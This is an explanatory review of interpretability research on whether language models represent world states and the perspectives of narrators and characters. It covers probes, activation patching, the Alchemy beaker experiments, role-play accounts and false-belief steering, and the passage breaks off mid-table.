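# Whose world a language model represents: testing for world states when text contains fiction, falsehood, many speakers and gaps

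## What a causal test of a world representation does, and what it takes for granted

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Most text is about something, such as people, rooms, or who knows what is in a box. Researchers have therefore asked whether a network that learns only from text also comes to represent the situations described in it, and in what form. The facts of such a situation make up a *world state*, a set of values such as "the key is in the jar" and "the door is locked". In a causal test of a world representation, the researcher locates the numbers inside the network that seem to carry one of these values, changes them, and checks whether the output changes as the new value would require.

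Early tests of this sort used a board game and short texts about beakers, with encouraging results. Novels, news reports and conversations differ from these because they contain fiction, errors, disagreements and gaps. A model that handles them might use a single world state for all its answers, keep separate values for each speaker, or leave values unfinished until it needs them to answer a question.

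### Predicting words and tracking facts

Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program compares this prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that govern its computation) to reduce the difference. Training scores only these predictions, not whether the model represents the objects a text describes, such as keys or boxes.

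Predicting text well often depends on knowing the state of the situation it describes. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of John, who leaves some beer in a cooler and goes off to play volleyball. If someone takes the beer before he returns, a reader expects John to find it "gone". If someone takes the ice instead, the reader expects him to find the beer "warm", however many sentences separate the theft from his return. A network that kept track of the cooler's contents would predict the right word in both versions. But it is hard to tell from a network's predictions alone whether it does this or relies on associations between words.

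While it processes a text, the network computes a great many intermediate numbers, its *activations*. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. The vector is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer l as

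hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the stream after the attention step has made its addition. The attention step (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the MLP step transforms each position on its own. Since layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything that earlier layers wrote there. That makes it a convenient place for reading and for editing: a researcher who alters the vector at one position and layer alters what every later layer reads from that position.

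### Reading a value out, and changing it

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. Suppose the property is whether the key is in the jar. The researcher runs the model on many texts with known answers, records the activations, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the model is a function f from a text x to a prediction, fₗ(x) stands for the activations at layer l, and the probe is a separate function g from fₗ(x) to the property z. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so fitting one means looking for a direction that separates the key-in-jar texts from the others.

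A probe's high accuracy means little by itself. Belinkov reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. To correct for this, Hewitt and Liang used a *control task*, in which they gave the examples random labels, trained the probe again, and subtracted its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. They found that the difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones.

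No control of this kind can establish whether the model uses the information a probe finds. The probe's score doesn't depend on the model's own predictions, so a probe can succeed on information the model doesn't use. Belinkov describes two experiments that support this. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out the directions they found. The model predicted words nearly as well without some of the properties that were easy to decode. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so that it could not help with the task, and a probe could still learn to read the property. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier found that when they used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, the model did better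 on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Models therefore use some decodable properties but not others, and a researcher can't tell which from a probe's accuracy. For this reason, Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure in the activations that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

Testing whether a representation is causally relevant requires an intervention. In *steering*, the researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations, such as the average difference in activations between key-in-jar texts and key-in-drawer texts, and observes whether the output moves towards the jar. An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, uses a pair of texts that differ in one fact. The researcher runs the model on the drawer text and saves the activations at a chosen position and layer, then runs it on the jar text, replacing the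 activations at that position and layer with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "drawer", the swapped activations caused the change. An advantage of swapping is that it inserts activations the model produces for some text, whereas a steering vector, scaled up far enough, can push the network into states that no text would produce.

Swapped activations can carry different information than researchers expect. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, add instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and end by asking what one box contains. They copied middle-layer activations at the last token of one text into a run on a second text, which had different objects in a different order. The model then named objects from the second text according to their place in the list, so the copied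 activations carried something like "the third item" rather than a particular object. Even when a swap succeeds, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues note that the direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only place where the model encodes refusal.

A board game is the easy case for a causal test because every sequence of moves fixes exactly one position. The researcher has a correct label for each square at each moment, and can compute which moves would be legal after an edit. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used a small transformer trained only on move sequences from the game of Othello. A non-linear probe could read the board from the activations, and editing the activations to represent a different board changed the predicted moves to match. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did poorly.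 *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the labels. The network encoded each square relative to the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and a linear probe worked with those labels. So even in Othello, the encoding depended on a viewpoint, which linear probes with the wrong labels missed.

### The beaker experiment of 2021

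*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) reports an early version of the test for language. It used BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), which differ in design from most models in use now. In both, an encoder turns the whole text into one vector per token, and a decoder generates a continuation from those vectors. The encoder uses the text on both sides of each token, so the vector for an early word can reflect a later sentence.

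Li and colleagues used two kinds of text, Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text opens by stating what each beaker contains, in a fixed form ("the first beaker has 2 green"), and continues with human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix the coloured liquids. The TextWorld texts are transcripts of computer-generated adventure games, with rooms, chests and keys. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on these texts to produce the next instruction or the next move in the game. Then they froze the encoder and probed it.

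The labels are based on the *information state*, a notion from linguistics that means the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A proposition is true if it holds in all of those situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. In Alchemy, the set always contains one situation because the declaration covers every beaker and every instruction has one definite result. In TextWorld, some propositions are unknown because, for example, the player may not have tried the key in the door yet.

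The probe read a beaker's state by averaging the encoder's vectors over the words of that beaker's opening description, applying a linear transformation, and picking the candidate sentence, such as "the second beaker has 3 red", whose encoding matched best. It therefore read the *final* contents from the words that give the *initial* contents. On Alchemy it got 75.0 per cent of beakers right for BART and 75.5 per cent for T5, but it got every beaker right in only 7.6 per cent of texts for BART and 14.3 per cent for T5. On TextWorld the figures for complete states were 48.7 and 53.8 per cent. Most of this ability came from the models' original training, since the T5 figure for single beakers was still 74.1 per cent without any fine-tuning on Alchemy.

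The relevant baseline is a rule that assumes nothing ever changes, which gets 62.7 per cent of beakers right because most instructions leave most beakers alone. For BART, Li and colleagues report error rates of 13.3 per cent on beakers that no instruction touched and 44.6 per cent on the others. These figures imply that about 54 of the probe's 75 percentage points of accuracy came from untouched beakers. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) credits the earlier *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) with the finding that most of the accuracy came from trivial cases. For beakers whose contents changed, the probe was still right a little over half the time, whereas the no-change rule is always wrong.

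In Alchemy, the information about each beaker was also localized. A probe on the words for one beaker could hardly recover the state of any other. This locality made the intervention possible.

1. Li and colleagues wrote two discourses with the same opening declaration. One ended with an instruction that emptied beaker 1, the other with an instruction that emptied beaker 2.
2. They ran the encoder on both.
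3. In the encoding of the beaker 1 discourse, they replaced the vectors for the description of beaker 2 with the corresponding vectors from the beaker 2 discourse. No text had produced this mixed encoding. If the vectors carried the state, it described a situation in which both beakers were empty.
4. They let the decoder write continuations, and counted those that were consistent with that situation. Draining, pouring or mixing from an empty beaker counted as an inconsistency.

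The table gives the share of consistent continuations in per cent, with BART before the stroke and T5 after it.

| Encoding that the decoder received | Consistent with both beakers empty | Consistent with beaker 1 empty | Consistent with beaker 2 empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker 1 drained | 20.4 / 37.9 | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 |
| Beaker 2 drained | 16.1 / 29.1 | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 |
| Mixed | 57.7 / 75.4 | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

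The last column shows the effect of the swap most clearly. The share of BART's continuations consistent with an empty beaker 2 rose from 21.6 per cent before the swap to 64.8 per cent after it. The first figure is not zero because a continuation that does nothing with the beaker counts as consistent. For T5 the share rose from 40.8 to 84.5 per cent. The edit also did some damage, since continuations were consistent with an empty beaker 1 less often than before. Still, the vectors for a beaker's description affected what the model wrote about that beaker, in the predicted direction, which no probe score could have established. Li and colleagues noted that the experiment relates state to behaviour only in a very general way, and leaves open whether a model's mistakes in writing come from mistakes in its state.

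*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models on Alchemy through their predictions and reported results contrary to those of 2021. Kim and Schuster tested Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the box task that Tang and colleagues later used. Only the GPT-3.5 models, which were trained on large amounts of code, could track the boxes' contents. The artificial format seems to have been part of the difficulty. Drożdż and Heilbron used short, readable stories and found that a model with 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy.

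A model may do the task without storing a full world state. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the box texts in CodeLlama-13B. Probes for the contents of the box in question reached an accuracy near 0.9, while probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3, counting only objects that the text had mentioned. CodeLlama reads from left to right, so its vectors for the opening description, unlike BART's, cannot reflect what later instructions do. A state like the one Li and colleagues edited may therefore not exist in such a model, or may be in a different place.

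### Four assumptions, and a passage that breaks them

Four properties of the beaker texts made the test simple. The texts were sincere, in that the opening declaration asserts what the beakers hold and nothing in them is fiction or supposition. They were correct, so a label computed from the text was also true of the beakers. They had one viewpoint, and they settled every fact the probe was meant to recover. TextWorld transcripts don't settle every fact, so Li and colleagues had to train another model to predict the facts from a transcript, and they labelled as unknown any that it could not predict with enough confidence. They ran the intervention only on Alchemy, in a version with computer-generated text.

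Now take a passage from an imaginary novel.

> I have told nobody this. On the night of the storm I took the boathouse key out of the drawer and dropped it in the flour jar. Marta came down at six, told the constable that the key was in the drawer, and put on her coat to show him.

The boathouse does not exist, and the novelist does not claim that it does. "The key is in the jar" is true only in the story, so the passage is not sincere in the way the beaker texts were. Marta's statement is false even in the story, although the words "the key was in the drawer" appear in the text as plainly as the narrator's confession. Her mistake also adds another viewpoint, because Marta believes the key is in the drawer while the narrator believes it is in the jar, and the constable may by now agree with Marta. The coat must have some colour, but the passage does not mention it.

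Suppose a researcher repeats the swap here, taking the replacement activations from a twin passage in which the narrator drops the key down the well. If the edit works, the answer to "Where is the key?" should change to "the well", while the answer to "Where will Marta look?" should remain "the drawer". Answers about real boathouses should not change. In Alchemy, the edited state could be tested with only one kind of question, so a success could not show whether the edit had changed the facts, somebody's view of the facts, or every mention of a key. A continuation with a grey coat is as consistent with the passage as one with a red coat, so counting consistent continuations would include both and reveal nothing about what the model represents.

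Psychologists call what a human reader takes away from such a passage a *situation model*, a term from van Dijk and Kintsch. Until the early 1980s many of them thought of comprehension as building a representation of the text itself. In 1983 a book by van Dijk and Kintsch and another by Johnson-Laird turned attention to the reader's representation of the situation that the text describes. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, describe it as a mix of what the text states and what the reader infers. They illustrate it with an experiment by Bransford and colleagues. People heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath *them*. Later, many wrongly recognised a sentence in which the fish swam beneath *it*. When the turtles rested *beside* the log, people rarely made this mistake. The wording changes in the same way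 in both cases, but the two sentences describe the same layout only when the turtles are on the log. Researchers disagree about which inferences readers routinely draw. McClelland and colleagues add that a reader's interpretation may be incomplete or inaccurate, that the situation may be imaginary, and that much depends on what the reader thinks the speaker knows and wants.

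## Deciding whose world the test is about

A researcher may find activations that encode "the key is in the jar" for the boathouse passage. The researcher still has to say whether those activations represent the story, someone's view of it, or the real world, because that determines which of the model's answers should change when the activations are edited.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

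A *perspective* is the point of view a claim expresses. It may belong to the narrator, a character, a quoted speaker, or the role the model is playing. A model could handle several perspectives in at least three ways.

The *single-world hypothesis* is that the model keeps one world state for a text and uses it to answer every question about the text. In the strict form, the model uses one value for the key's location to answer both "Where is the key?" and "Where will Marta look?", so it gets the second answer wrong whenever Marta is mistaken about where the key is. A looser form lets the state include facts about people, such as "Marta thinks the key is in the drawer". This form is hard to refute, because any separate value for Marta counts as another fact about the world. Anyone testing the hypothesis therefore has to specify which answers are supposed to share a value.

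According to the *speaker-relative hypothesis*, the model keeps a separate value for each perspective. It would hold "jar" for the narrator and "drawer" for Marta, and a researcher could change either without changing the other.

*Answer-time assembly* is the possibility that the model stores only references to parts of the text and works out a value when a question needs it. By the end of the passage, it would have stored where the narrator's and Marta's claims about the key appear in the text, but not where either of them says the key is. The CodeLlama results of Tang and colleagues are consistent with this, since their probes could read the contents of the box in question but not the location of every object.

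| Hypothesis | What a probe should find before any question | What should happen when an edit moves the key to the well |
|---|---|---|
| Single-world, strict form | One location for the key | The answers about the key and about Marta both change to the well |
| Speaker-relative | "Jar" for the narrator, "drawer" for Marta | The answer about the key changes, and Marta still looks in the drawer |
| Answer-time assembly | Who made which claim and where, but no finished location | An edit to the passage works only if it alters what the model later fetches, and an edit at the end of a question alters only that answer |

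If a model answers both questions correctly before any edit, the strict single-world form is false for that text. The other two hypotheses can produce the same answers, so the researcher has to compare edits at different positions in the text to tell them apart. Mixtures are also possible, since a model might store the key's location, already worked out from the narrator's account, but answer the question about Marta by copying what she told the constable.

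### Many authors, one corpus

Language models learn from documents by a great many people, who disagree with one another. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model trained on such documents should represent the beliefs of whoever seems to have written the text at hand. He describes how a corpus comes about with the belief-desire-intention model, a general account of goal-directed behaviour. An agent has beliefs B about the state of the world, for instance a probability for each possible state, and desires D, which rank the states it might bring about. From these it forms an intention I, here an intention to communicate something, and acts on it by producing an utterance U:

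(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention( · | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance( · | I)

where "~" means "drawn at random from". The model sees only the utterances during training. But a model that can work out something about B from the opening of a document will predict the rest of it better. Andreas imagines a text that promises the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some estimate of what else a person with this belief would think, even though the belief is presumably false and rare in the training data.

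Andreas makes two claims about existing models. C1 is that, when predicting words, they sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. C2 is that these representations causally affect the prediction, as a writer's state of mind affects what the writer writes. He calls the training corpus an "incoherent internet" because its documents contradict each other, although a single document, written by one person with one purpose, is mostly coherent. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition, and that beliefs exist only for the individual agents it models in a given context. He is replying to Hase and colleagues, who had ascribed beliefs to whole models and tried to make them more consistent.

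Andreas's own experiment uses an imaginary encyclopedia. Authors of type A believe one set of propositions, authors of type B believe a different set, and authors of type O believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. The author's type was not given anywhere in the data. He then trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running state forward, on these articles. Its state had 512 dimensions.

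When Andreas sampled new articles from the trained network, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and the remaining 36 per cent only with an O author. The network had therefore learned to stay with one author throughout an article. A linear probe on the state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy on new articles, which supports C1. To test C2, he set the network's initial state to the average state from A articles. The network then produced A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time, and the rest of the samples were of type O.

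This result is causal but coarse. An LSTM's state holds all it has retained of the earlier text, so replacing the whole state shows that the author's type is somewhere in it, but not where. A more serious limit for a passage like Marta's is that every article in the encyclopedia has one author and mentions nobody else's opinion. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can infer who is writing, but not whether it can keep two people's views apart within one text, which is the part of C1 about "other agents".

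Andreas's other evidence is also about one perspective at a time. Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Lin and colleagues asked models questions to which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. The models gave true answers 58 per cent of the time when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, against about 38 per cent with an ordinary prompt and less than 20 per cent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Andreas also counts Li and colleagues' beaker experiment as evidence about beliefs, and writes that the models never poured from a beaker edited to be empty. But Li and colleagues found that about a third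 of BART's continuations were inconsistent with the beaker being empty.

Andreas himself describes all these findings as narrow slices that are useful for particular tasks. He adds that when a network must discover a hidden variable without labels, it often learns the wrong values.

### Role-play, and the view that the assistant has beliefs

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. To make a chatbot from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, a developer starts the conversation with a hidden text containing a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then continues the conversation as such a character plausibly would. On this account, which they describe as "role-play all the way down", any beliefs in the conversation belong to the character. The *simulator*, which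 is the model plus the procedure for sampling its words, has no beliefs of its own.

Shanahan and colleagues also argue that the model's output reflects a distribution over the many characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than a single chosen character. This distribution narrows as the conversation goes on. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to choose the object. A person would think of an object and stick to it, but the chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues say this is what a user would see, but they give no counts. They also note that a chatbot could easily commit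 to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue.

The game illustrates answer-time assembly well, but the role-play account does not entail that hypothesis. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. Their account covers which beliefs it makes sense to talk about, and it is compatible with several arrangements of the activations. In one of their examples, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as the champions. They interpret this as a character speaking from the standpoint of 2018. An equally good interpretation is that the model has an outdated value for "world champions" that it uses whatever role it plays. The output alone cannot decide between these interpretations, so one would have to test whether the value stays the same when the character changes.

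Shanahan and colleagues wrote the account for base models and call the effect of further training on it "unclear". That matters because nearly everyone now uses models after *post-training*, in which developers train a text predictor further, often with human ratings, to behave as an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the role-play idea to post-trained models. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during its first training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports consistent evidence that training models on third-person stories about human characters can transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant, even though the stories contain no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the same activations represent both the characters and the Assistant,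 a researcher who edits a character's trait may also change the Assistant.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) argues against treating a trained assistant as mere role-play. When an improvising actor plays an angry character, the actor's real intentions explain why the character sounds angry. If a language model has no such states, something else must explain why attributing beliefs and goals to it is so useful for predicting its behaviour. Perhaps the model combines patterns of human behaviour from its training text. Shevlin finds this explanation plausible for base models, which drift between voices, but less so for assistants that keep a consistent personality, take in new information and cooperate with others. He concludes that it may be justified to attribute beliefs to such assistants in a limited, graded way.

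An experiment by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, bears on this disagreement. They fine-tuned the model Alpaca on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested it on other, factually unrelated questions. The share of true answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on false answers lowered it to 10 per cent, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. Joshi and colleagues infer that training on true answers moved the model towards a truthful persona it had already learned from its corpus. They also note that many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. Even without this weakness, the result would not show whether the model had acquired beliefs or adopted a truthful role, because either would improve its answers on unrelated topics.

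Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that beliefs belong to a character that emerges in the exchange between the user and one or more models. Jonathan Birch considers the lasting character an illusion, partly because different data centres may process successive turns of one conversation. Keeling and Street reply that the character was never inside any one model, and that attributing beliefs to it is justified if doing so predicts the conversation better than lower-level descriptions. If they are right, activations can hold only part of what a character believes, since much of it is in the record of the conversation. An edit to the activations during one reply would then have lasting effects only through the words the model writes under the edit.

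Researchers can run a causal test before this dispute is settled by treating the assistant's view as one more perspective and naming it like any other. They can then find out whether it has a special status by measuring how far its values carry over to the other roles the model plays.

### Are the model's states about the text or about the world?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to ascribing beliefs to a model trained only on text. It rests on a state's standard of correctness, which is what the state must achieve to avoid being defective. The standard for belief is truth. If someone believes she is the head chef of a French restaurant and is not, her belief is defective, but nothing is wrong if she merely imagines it. Training on text adjusts a model's internal states to help predict the next token, so their standard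 is how well they capture the training data.

Hofweber and colleagues apply this even to a model that represents the world in order to predict text. If a simpler but inaccurate picture of the world predicted the data better, that picture would serve its purpose. By the same reasoning, they deny that a text-only model ought to be consistent, because its training text is inconsistent. They do think that a model can acquire beliefs when its developers reward it for truthful answers, connect it to a camera, or select true text for its training. They have doubts about the rewards, though, because human raters can only reward what they believe to be true. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a related conclusion through the philosophy of scientific models. He holds that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which its makers define by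 how they filter the data and train the model, and does not directly represent the world.

The argument about standards is convincing about what the states are for, but probes and edits measure which facts the states vary with and what effect the states have. A state could exist only because it helps to predict text and still follow the truth closely, if following the truth is a good way to predict text.

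Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how this can happen. They wanted to explain *truth directions*, which are directions in activation space along which true and false statements separate. They trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens, each with a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct. Otherwise both were random. A network that recognises the first attribute as wrong can therefore stop expecting the second to be right. When the number of possible attributes is very large, this knowledge reduces the average loss on the second attribute by

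H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is the uncertainty about whether the sequence is a true one. The saving is greatest when half the sequences are true. The networks first memorised which attribute goes with which subject and later developed a linear separation between true and false sequences, although training scored only their predictions.

So prediction alone can produce something that looks like a representation of truth, although Ravfogel and colleagues define the correct attribute of a subject as the frequent one. The mechanism also depends on false statements occurring together. To test this in real text, they used news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. Two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false at a rate of 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected by chance. However, such labels usually record whether an article presents an event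 as having happened, so the figure may reflect articles with many denials more than articles with many errors. Joshi and colleagues give further evidence that the arrangement of the corpus matters. They trained small networks on arithmetic from invented agents. A probe could predict more easily whether a network would answer truthfully when some agents were reliable about everything than when each was reliable about different operations.

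Hofweber and colleagues are still right about a practical danger. A probe fitted to statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" cannot distinguish what is true from what most texts say, because the two coincide for such statements. The same confusion can arise within a single story. The boathouse passage mentions the drawer twice and the jar once, so a state that followed the most frequent claim would represent "drawer", although the correct answer according to the narrator is "jar". A researcher has to choose whether to label what is true or what is said most often, and include texts where the two differ.

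The choice affects the measurement of answers as well. Hofweber and colleagues propose to define a model's degree of confidence in a proposition p as

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

where as(p) is the total probability that the model gives to ways of agreeing after "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for ways of disagreeing. Dividing by the sum removes evasive replies. But if the question "Is it the case that the key is in the drawer?" follows the boathouse passage, the right answer depends on whether the narrator or Marta is supposed to reply. The formula gives a number in either case, and the number means something definite only once the question specifies a perspective.

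### A coin, a key and three answers

A small calculation shows how much a predictor loses by ignoring perspectives. A box holds either a coin or a key, and before anyone speaks the two are equally likely. Ann has looked into the box, and people who have looked report its contents correctly 9 times in 10. Ben has not looked. He guesses and sticks to his guess. Ann says there is a coin, and Ben says there is a key.

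Ben's guess is equally likely whatever the box holds, so it carries no information. Ann's report does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a coin is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The story then gives three more answers to the question of what is in the box. The narrator reports its real contents, so the correct probability of "coin" is 0.9. It is 1 for Ann, who is certain to repeat "coin", and 0 for Ben, who is certain to repeat "key".

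The usual training loss for a prediction is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the answer that actually came. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Suppose first that a model has to use the same probability q of "coin" for all three answers. Its average loss is

L(q) = −(1/3) × [(0.9 + 1 + 0) ln q + (0.1 + 0 + 1) ln(1 − q)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 1.9 / 3 ≈ 0.633, the mean of the three correct probabilities. The table compares this compromise with two alternatives. In one, the model uses its best estimate of the box's contents for everybody. In the other, it uses a separate value for each perspective.

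| Who answers | Loss with 0.9 for all | Loss with 0.633 for all | Loss with separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | 0.325 | 0.511 | 0.325 |
| Ann | 0.105 | 0.457 | 0 |
| Ben | 2.303 | 1.003 | 0 |
| Average | 0.911 | 0.657 | 0.108 |

The average loss is 0.657 nats per answer with the best shared value, 0.633, and 0.108 with separate values. The loss that remains with separate values comes entirely from the narrator's answer, because nobody can know in advance whether Ann was right. Using the best estimate of the box for everyone gives a loss of 0.911 nats, which is worse than treating every answer as a coin toss (0.693), because it gives Ben's answer a low probability. The shared value of 0.633 avoids such a large loss on Ben's answer, but it doesn't match anyone's view of the box.

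The gap of 0.549 nats is the information that the speaker's identity carries about the answer. In general, if the correct probabilities for several equally frequent perspectives are p₁ to pₙ, with mean p̄, using a single shared value adds at least H₂(p̄) minus the average of the H₂(pᵢ) to the loss. This quantity is zero only when all the pᵢ are equal. Without Ben, the best shared value for the narrator and Ann is 0.95. The loss is then 0.199 nats per answer, compared with 0.163 with separate values, so the gap shrinks to 0.036. Nearly all the pressure to distinguish perspectives therefore comes from Ben, who is wrong and continues to speak. In a real corpus, the strength of that pressure depends on how often texts return to such speakers. The example fixes this frequency at one answer in three.

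The calculation proves that any predictor with an average loss below 0.657 nats on these answers must make its predictions depend on who is answering, and in that sense must track perspectives. A trained network may not do so, because training may stop at a worse solution, or because the gain on ordinary text may be too small or too rare for the network to learn the distinction.

The calculation also does not prove that a network which tracks perspectives lacks a shared world. The narrator's 0.9 is an estimate of what is in the box, made by weighing Ann's report and ignoring Ben's. A model could reach 0.108 by keeping that estimate as its one world state and separately recording what each person said. It could also reach 0.108 if it produced Ann's and Ben's answers by copying their earlier words, without storing a value for what either of them believes, as in answer-time assembly.

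The first step in a causal test, before training a probe, should be to write down whose view of which fact the activations are supposed to carry, and at what point in the text. For example, "After Ben has spoken, these activations carry the contents of the box as the narrator would report them" is specific enough to be shown false, whereas "These activations encode the contents of the box" is too vague. The researcher should then list the answers that an edit to the activations must change and those it must leave alone. The second list must include an answer from at least one speaker who disagrees with the perspective under test. If everybody in the story agrees, one shared value predicts the answers almost as well as several separate ones, so correct answers reveal very little about which the model uses.

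## Telling a character's belief from the facts of the story

One way to separate a belief from a fact is to tell a story about a character who believes something false. Psychologists wrote such stories to find out whether young children understand that other people can believe things the children know to be false. Researchers who study language models have used the stories to test first the models' answers and later their activations.

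### The false-belief task

In the Sally-Anne test, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used in 1985, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers from the marble's real location picks the box. If Sally had watched the move, "the box" would be right, and the experimenter couldn't tell from that answer whether the child had considered what Sally believed.

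The boathouse passage has the same structure as the Sally-Anne story, except that Marta tells the constable what she believes, so a model can answer by copying her words. Nobody in the Sally-Anne story says what Sally believes after the move, so the reader has to infer it from what she saw and what she missed.

Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*. In 2023 Kosinski reported that language models could solve such tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman altered Kosinski's stories while keeping the principle of the task intact, and the models failed. Ullman concedes that a critic could dismiss the altered stories as outliers. Still, a model could pass the standard stories either by inferring Sally's belief or by having learned that the first place mentioned is usually the answer.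 Its score would be the same either way, which is a reason to look at the activations.

### Probing and steering two views of one story

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked inside Mistral-7B-Instruct for representations of both a character's beliefs and the facts of the story. They used BigToM, a collection of short stories that each come in two versions. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version and misses it in the false-belief version. The researchers added a statement to the end of each story, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and gave it two labels, one for whether the character would agree with it and one for whether an all-knowing observer, which they call the oracle, would agree.

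The attention step in each layer consists of many parallel units, called *heads*, each of which moves its own selection of information between token positions. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each head's output at the last token. The best probe identified the oracle's view with 97.8 per cent accuracy. For the character's view, the best accuracy was 78.3 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and most heads did no better than guessing. A third kind of probe, trained to identify the combination of the two views, reached 79.0 per cent, where guessing gives 25.

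The figures for the character's view are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that a head encodes two separate facts, whether the statement is true of the pitcher and whether Noor saw the swap. Noor agrees with a true statement if she saw the swap, and with a false one if she didn't. If the four combinations are equally common, a weighted sum of the two facts can get at most three of them right. A linear probe could therefore reach 75 per cent on a head that doesn't encode Noor's belief itself. Zhu and colleagues used 75 per cent as the baseline in their significance tests, and the best head scored about three points higher. The combined probe could also succeed using only the two separate facts, because together they determine both views.

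Zhu and colleagues then steered the model by adding a fixed direction to the outputs of the heads with the best probes, and asked it to choose between two answers about the character's belief. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column counts a story only if the model answered both of its versions correctly.

| Model and added direction | True-belief version | False-belief version | Both |
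|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, towards "the character agrees" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from "the oracle agrees" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, towards "the character agrees and the oracle doesn't" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, towards "the character agrees and the oracle doesn't" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

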